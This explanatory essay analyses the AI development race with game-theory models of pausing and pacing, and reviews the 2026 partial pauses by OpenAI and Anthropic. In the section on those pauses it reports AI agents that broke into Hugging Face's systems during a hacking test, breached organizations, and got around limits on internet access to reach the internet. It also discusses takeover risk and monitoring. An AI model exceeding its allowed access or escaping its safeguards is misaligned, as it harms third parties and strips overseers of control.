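Hassabis said he would support a pause if everybody else stopped. If he meant it, he was describing a coordination game, in which each player wants to stop if the others do. Transformer describes the executives at Davos as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, but a player in that game would continue even if everybody else stopped.

The race in the example is a preemption game at some times and a war of attrition at others. Suppose each developer has to choose at the start whether to stop in year 1 or year 4. The table shows what each choice is worth.

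| | Rival stops in year 1 | Rival stops in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stops in year 1 | 10.5 | 3.7 |
| Developer stops in year 4 | 15.4 | 7.6 |

Year 4 is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the race starts as a prisoner's dilemma. After year 4, a developer no longer wants to continue if its rival stops, because the danger is too high, and the race becomes a coordination game. People who disagree about which game it is may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous the next step would be.

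A simpler calculation leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that building a superhuman AI first is worth *W*, a disaster is worth −*D* to everyone, the present situation is worth 0, and the chance of a disaster is *p*. If the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. This is negative, and holding back is better, when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal in size.

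But if the rival builds, it is better to try to win, as in Tan's race. There are then two equilibria, one in which both build and one in which both hold back, and an agreement depends more on reassuring each side that the other will hold back than on punishing violations. How easily this condition holds depends on who decides. Someone who expects advanced AI to add centuries to their life, as in Bostrom's calculation, may value winning almost as much as they fear a disaster.

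A more pessimistic argument is that no pause can last, because the race ends once a developer's AI gives it a permanent lead. People often cooperate when they expect to meet again, since anyone who cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation later. But nobody could punish a developer with a permanent lead. Each developer would know this and fear that the others were already cheating in secret. A paused developer could disguise forbidden work as safety research, and the developers least worried about the danger would be the most likely to cheat.

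This argument is strongest if the winner can expect to benefit from winning. If a rushed AI would probably destroy its maker too, developers have much less to gain by cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the developers stop in year 4 without any threat of punishment, because neither wants to be the one that continues. Secrecy is also only part of the problem, since large data centers and advanced chip factories are easier to find than software. But a pause that limited only computing power could fail if somebody discovered how to build a dangerous system with less of it.

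### What the model leaves out

Fudenberg and Koh prove the frozen-rival threshold for more than two developers, but they study detection lags and doubt only in the two-developer case. A larger group has more members who might never stop, and in their model one developer who never stops is enough to keep the danger going for everyone. Any pause would have to cover several American companies and their Chinese rivals, as the letter's signatories recognized when they asked for all key actors to take part.

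The two developers in the model are also equally advanced. Suppose instead that one is a year behind when the leader stops in year 4. The risk depends only on the most advanced technology, so the follower could catch up without adding to it, and would have a strong incentive to do so. The leader's profit would then fall by about a quarter. The leader might therefore refuse to stop unless the follower stopped as well, which the follower would see as agreeing to stay behind permanently.

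The model assumes that developers know how the hazard depends on how advanced the technology is, but real developers disagree widely about the danger. In the example, a developer that thinks the hazard is half as large would stop in year 8 instead of year 4. Its rival could not easily tell whether that developer would stop later or never.

Safety research doesn't affect the hazard in the model either, so a six-month pause in year 2 would only delay the same risks. The letter's signatories asked for a pause so that developers could make the next systems safer, which would lower the hazard at every later stage. Fudenberg and Koh's results therefore neither support nor refute the claim that a six-month pause would have been useful.

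Developers can restart training after a temporary pause. Fudenberg and Koh leave this case for future work, because such developers have to keep choosing restraint instead of choosing it once. This omission limits how well their model fits recent events, since the AI companies that stopped parts of their work in 2026 intended to resume it. If its rivals do not join, a company loses less from a reversible pause than from a permanent one, so it may be more willing to go first. But its rivals have less reason to follow, because they cannot count on the pause to last.

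## The partial pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work, intending to resume it, while rivals continued theirs. Three of the four main halts came after security incidents. Anthropic presented the fourth, at the end of November, as a precaution.

### A letter and three halts

In July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures by the end of the month. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI might soon do much of the research that improves it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing this down but, unlike the signatories of the 2023 letter, did not ask anyone to stop. They wrote that the world did not yet have such tools, and that every company and country was under intense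 pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

During a test of their hacking skills that same month, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Agents are AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The table lists the halts that the companies announced afterward.

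| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | Incident beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until August 28 | The attack on Hugging Face |
| August 31 | Anthropic | Hacking tests by outsiders, and riskier kinds of training for several weeks | Its models' breaches of three organizations during tests |
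| By September 25 | OpenAI | Most work with its most capable models, including training and testing | An agent that got around limits on its internet access |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model for at least six weeks | None, according to the company |

Axios reported OpenAI's August halt, and Anthropic described its own in a post on August 31. The cause of the September pause is less clear. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* linked it to an internal model that got past safeguards and reached the internet. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

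A halt after an incident is weak evidence of restraint. BOAC suspended its Comet flights after the Elba crash, although no rival had grounded any aircraft. A company whose software has attacked another business risks lawsuits and investigations if it carries on, so stopping may be in its interest even if every rival continues. OpenAI did go further than the incident required. According to the Press Trust of India, it stopped the training run in which the agent had escaped its limits, then paused work on its other leading models. OpenAI later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Outsiders cannot easily check how large that cost was.

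### The September essay

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him, because he thought that in six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, if its aims were as far from what its makers intended, could take over much of the internet.

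He proposed pacing, which means letting AI's abilities grow only as fast as safety measures improve. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

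His plan had three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside their offices, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one a company can take alone.

Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced their support. Companies still kept releasing new models. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after the essay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical account of Amodei's proposals. These launches broke no promise, since Amodei had not asked companies to stop releasing models, but there is little sign that the endorsements slowed anyone down that fall.

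### The announcements of November 30

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued for turning pacing into law and reported that Anthropic had voluntarily put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January.

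UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that Amodei expected them to make up for some of the delay. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei described these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

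Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety work is allowed. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days far too short. He compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had described the September proposal as slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 when the driver ought to stop. After reading the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that slowing to 85 would have been a closer comparison. He supposes that once AI improves itself, it might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, in which case the 14-day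 waits would add up to 84 days.

Even that overstates the effect, because the old model keeps doing research during the wait. Suppose the new model makes research 50% faster. Work that takes the company 14 days with the old model would take a little over 9 days with the new one, so each wait delays research by less than 5 days, and six waits delay it by about four weeks.

A few hours after Amodei published his essay, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before crossing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than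 give up human control over the future.

### Developers who choose their speed

In *Racing to Ruin*, a developer that stops can never start again. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* allows partial pauses like those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Each of two developers chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing) and can change it at any time.

The safety level, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises steadily, but more slowly than the technology does when developers race. There is no danger as long as the more advanced developer stays at or below the safety level. If it goes above that level, a disaster can permanently end both developers' profits, and the hazard may grow the further above it the developer goes. The developers can therefore avoid all risk by advancing together at the rate the safety level rises.

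Whether they will do so depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose profits start at 1 a year and change at the same invented rates as in the example for *Racing to Ruin*, rising 40% with a developer's own full-speed progress and falling 30% with its rival's. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the interest rate is 15%. For simplicity, the hazard is the same at any distance above the safety level.

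If both developers race, their profits grow at 10% a year. If both pace, they progress half as fast, and their profits grow at 5%. Pacing together lowers each developer's profit growth by 5 percentage points, so both prefer it if the hazard is above 5% a year.

A developer loses more by slowing down while its rival races. Halving its progress lowers its growth by 20 points, and its rival does not slow down in return. But if the hazard is above 20%, the leading developer would rather slow down for a while, even against a rival that always races. Only the leader can reduce the danger this way.

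| Yearly hazard above the safety level | Value to each if both race | Value to each if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 10 | Racing |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 30% | 2.9 | 10 | Pacing |

Let α be the rate at which a developer's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety as a share of full speed. The two boundaries are then

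(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the developers expect of each other, as it did for the hospitals that could either race or wait together. Both would be better off pacing, but neither can make that happen if the other is determined to race.

Three changes make pacing more likely:

- Safety research speeds up. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed in the example, the boundaries would fall from 5% and 20% to 2.5% and 10%, because developers would give up less growth by matching it.
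- Racing becomes more dangerous.
- Developers care more about the distant future. This matters only if the hazard rises as the technology pulls further ahead, since patient developers then give more weight to the worst years.

Faster safety research does not always rule out a race. If the hazard starts at zero and rises gradually, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the technology can.

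Pacing also becomes harder if developers start late. Suppose the hazard in the example is 10% and the two developers are tied but already above the safety level. They would have to pause until safety caught up, and they would still be in danger while they waited. If that would take more than about 3.2 years, waiting is worth less to them than racing, so they keep racing.

### When a rival's progress is hidden

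Fudenberg and Koh also consider developers who can hide a new model until they deploy it. A developer can then race in secret while its rival keeps to the agreed speed. When the rival finds out, it starts racing too, but the cheater keeps its lead. The longer the rival takes to find out, the larger the lead and the more tempting it is to cheat.

In the example, pacing can survive any lag if the hazard is above 20%. With a hazard of 10%, it survives only if the lag is no longer than about three years and four months, and with a hazard of 6%, the limit is about eight months. Below 5%, pacing fails even with the shortest lag, because the developers would rather race anyway.

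The known gaps between companies' internal and released models range from weeks to months, so in this example secrecy would endanger pacing only when the hazard is not much above 5%. But the theory probably understates the problem, because it assumes that a hidden model is harmless until its developer deploys it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test.

### Why anyone stopped first

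A war of attrition gives each side a reason to hold out, yet OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work without waiting for their rivals. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be right.

Incidents explain the three earlier halts best. The November delay needs another explanation, if Anthropic's account of it is accurate.

One explanation is that the delay cost little because it was short and reversible. With the growth rates in the example, a developer that stopped completely for six weeks while its rival continued would end up with profits about 4.5% lower than if it had continued too. A developer that stopped permanently would give up all its future growth. Anthropic gave up less than a complete pause would have cost, since its smaller projects continued.

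A leader can also afford to find out whether its rival will cooperate. Suppose that in the example, with a hazard of 10%, the leader is half a year ahead and exactly at the safety level. If it slows down to the speed of safety, its rival needs a year to catch up, and there is no danger during that year. The results for the leader, if it earns 1 a year at the start, are as follows:

- If it races from the beginning, its future profits are worth 6.7.
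- If it slows down and the rival also slows down after catching up, they are worth 8.7.
- If it slows down and the rival keeps racing, so that the leader has to race again, they are worth 6.1.

Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks its rival is at least 23% likely to slow down too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race, loses only 1.5% compared with racing throughout.

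The fall's events partly fit this pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 led one widely used index at the end of September, so Anthropic may have had some room to wait, and Google kept launching models while Anthropic slowed down. But Google says the model it released on November 18 ranks first on another index, for coding, so Anthropic's lead was small at best. Google may also have kept launching models simply because it was ignoring calls for pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader slows down because it expects its rival to do the same after catching up, and nobody had yet seen a rival do that.

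Gains in reputation may have offset some of the cost of the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. The company had been listed for less than two weeks. A single price rise is weak evidence, since investors may have taken the delay as a sign of good management or reacted to something else that morning.

Amodei describes a slower effect on recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", in which a careful company attracts good staff and so gives rivals a reason to copy it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that this can work, but points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates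 who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice matters to them. He also objects that a company trying to lead on safety by leading the industry speeds up the AI race. Amodei admits that being ahead has this effect.

Anthropic may also hope for regulation. Amodei thinks that one careless company could endanger everyone, and that only a law can make every company comply. A company that already follows the proposed rules has less to lose when they become compulsory, and its example makes it harder for rivals to call the rules impractical. On this view, Anthropic was accepting a small loss now in the hope that a law would impose the same loss on its competitors, rather than giving way.

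Finally, the delay may not have been a sacrifice. Companies put off large projects for ordinary reasons, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November. Its decision to move staff from capabilities to safety is better evidence of a sacrifice, because those people would otherwise have been improving its products.

### Whether China would overtake

A common objection to pacing is that Chinese companies would overtake American ones that slowed down. Amodei himself uses this argument against a complete stop, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

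Freedom Bunker cites Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese progress did not slow at all, a six-week delay by every American company would use up about 12% to 23% of such a lead. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every new generation could use up the whole lead in two to six generations, if each wait delayed the next model by its full length.

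One reply is that followers draw on the leader's released models, as *Beware delaying public deployment* pointed out, so delaying the leader partly delays them too. If Chinese companies owed half of their progress to American models, a six-week delay in those models would shorten the lead by only three weeks. The one-half figure is hypothetical, and there is no reliable measurement of the true share. The reply also becomes weaker as followers catch up, because they have less to copy.

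Amodei relies more on other ways of keeping ahead, such as restricting exports of advanced chips and limiting Chinese companies' remote access to data centers. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to slow China, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. These measures make a pause safer for American companies, but they may make China less willing to join one. The disagreement over who should give up what would then resemble the one that delayed Israel's reform.

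Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the two countries. If so, a Chinese company that catches up does not add to the danger as long as it goes no further than the safety level. It would still reduce the leader's profit, and a government would also worry about military power, which the theory leaves out. If Chinese companies would then keep racing regardless, the leader's slowdown would only have gained time.

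### Whether limits protect the companies already ahead

Critics of government limits, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that such limits could mainly protect established companies. Brivael Le Pogam, a cofounder of the video company Argil, made a similar complaint about Amodei's second essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that regulating companies that can afford large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut others out. He also thought Amodei had written at length about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who could switch it off.

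The critics have an economic reason for suspicion, since a race uses up profits and an agreement to slow down can restore them, whether or not it makes anyone safer. This is why competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that governments may have to grant limited exemptions, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Firms could use a safety exemption as cover for a cartel.

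Some details of his proposal suggest the opposite. It would apply only to companies at the frontier, leave states free to pass stricter laws, and keep companies liable for the harm they cause. A waiting period also burdens whoever has the best model and gives followers time to catch up.

The objection that the rules would favor incumbents is stronger against Amodei's compulsory tests and audits than against his speed limit. A small company would be exempt until it approached the frontier and began to threaten the leaders, and it would then have to pay for a safety department that they already had. But a rule can reduce the danger and also enrich incumbents, so whether the companies are sincere doesn't settle whether these rules would reduce it.

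### How anyone could check

Amodei and OpenAI both want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards before AI becomes much more capable, but they differ on who should decide. OpenAI's plan relies on an agreement among companies, while Amodei's relies on law. The proposals also differ in how much outsiders could verify.

| Proposal | What outsiders could check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The July letter | Nothing yet, since the signatories asked for the tools to be developed | No deadline or limit |
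| Embedded evaluators | Offices, systems, internal risk assessments and training methods | Only companies that admit them |
| Amodei's proposed law | Results of tests by government agencies or licensed firms, which regulators could use to block training, internal use or release | No figures for the thresholds |
| OpenAI's limits | A published measure of how well its models predict text | Nobody appointed to verify it, and no penalty for breaking a limit |

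OpenAI's measure is perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure about the next word of a text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its progress over time, although competitors could use the information.

The measure is useful but limited. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a company could stay within a limit on it while its models became much more capable in other ways. OpenAI calculates the figures with its own internal software, so others cannot reproduce them.

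Embedded evaluators offer more because they can see a model before its release. Amodei compares them to the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. They would be free to publish their findings, apart from limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. Anthropic had begun working with some by the end of November. An evaluator who reported a secret training run would shorten the lag that makes cheating attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's theory. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to this kind of openness.

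Access alone may not be enough. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the alarming simulator test of MCAS, apparently without telling the agency. Evaluators from an independent organization rely on the company for access, though not for their salaries, and a rival learns nothing until they publish. They also cannot inspect a company that refuses to admit them. Amodei accepts that an authoritarian government might break an agreement in secret, and no Chinese company is known to have admitted outside evaluators of this kind.
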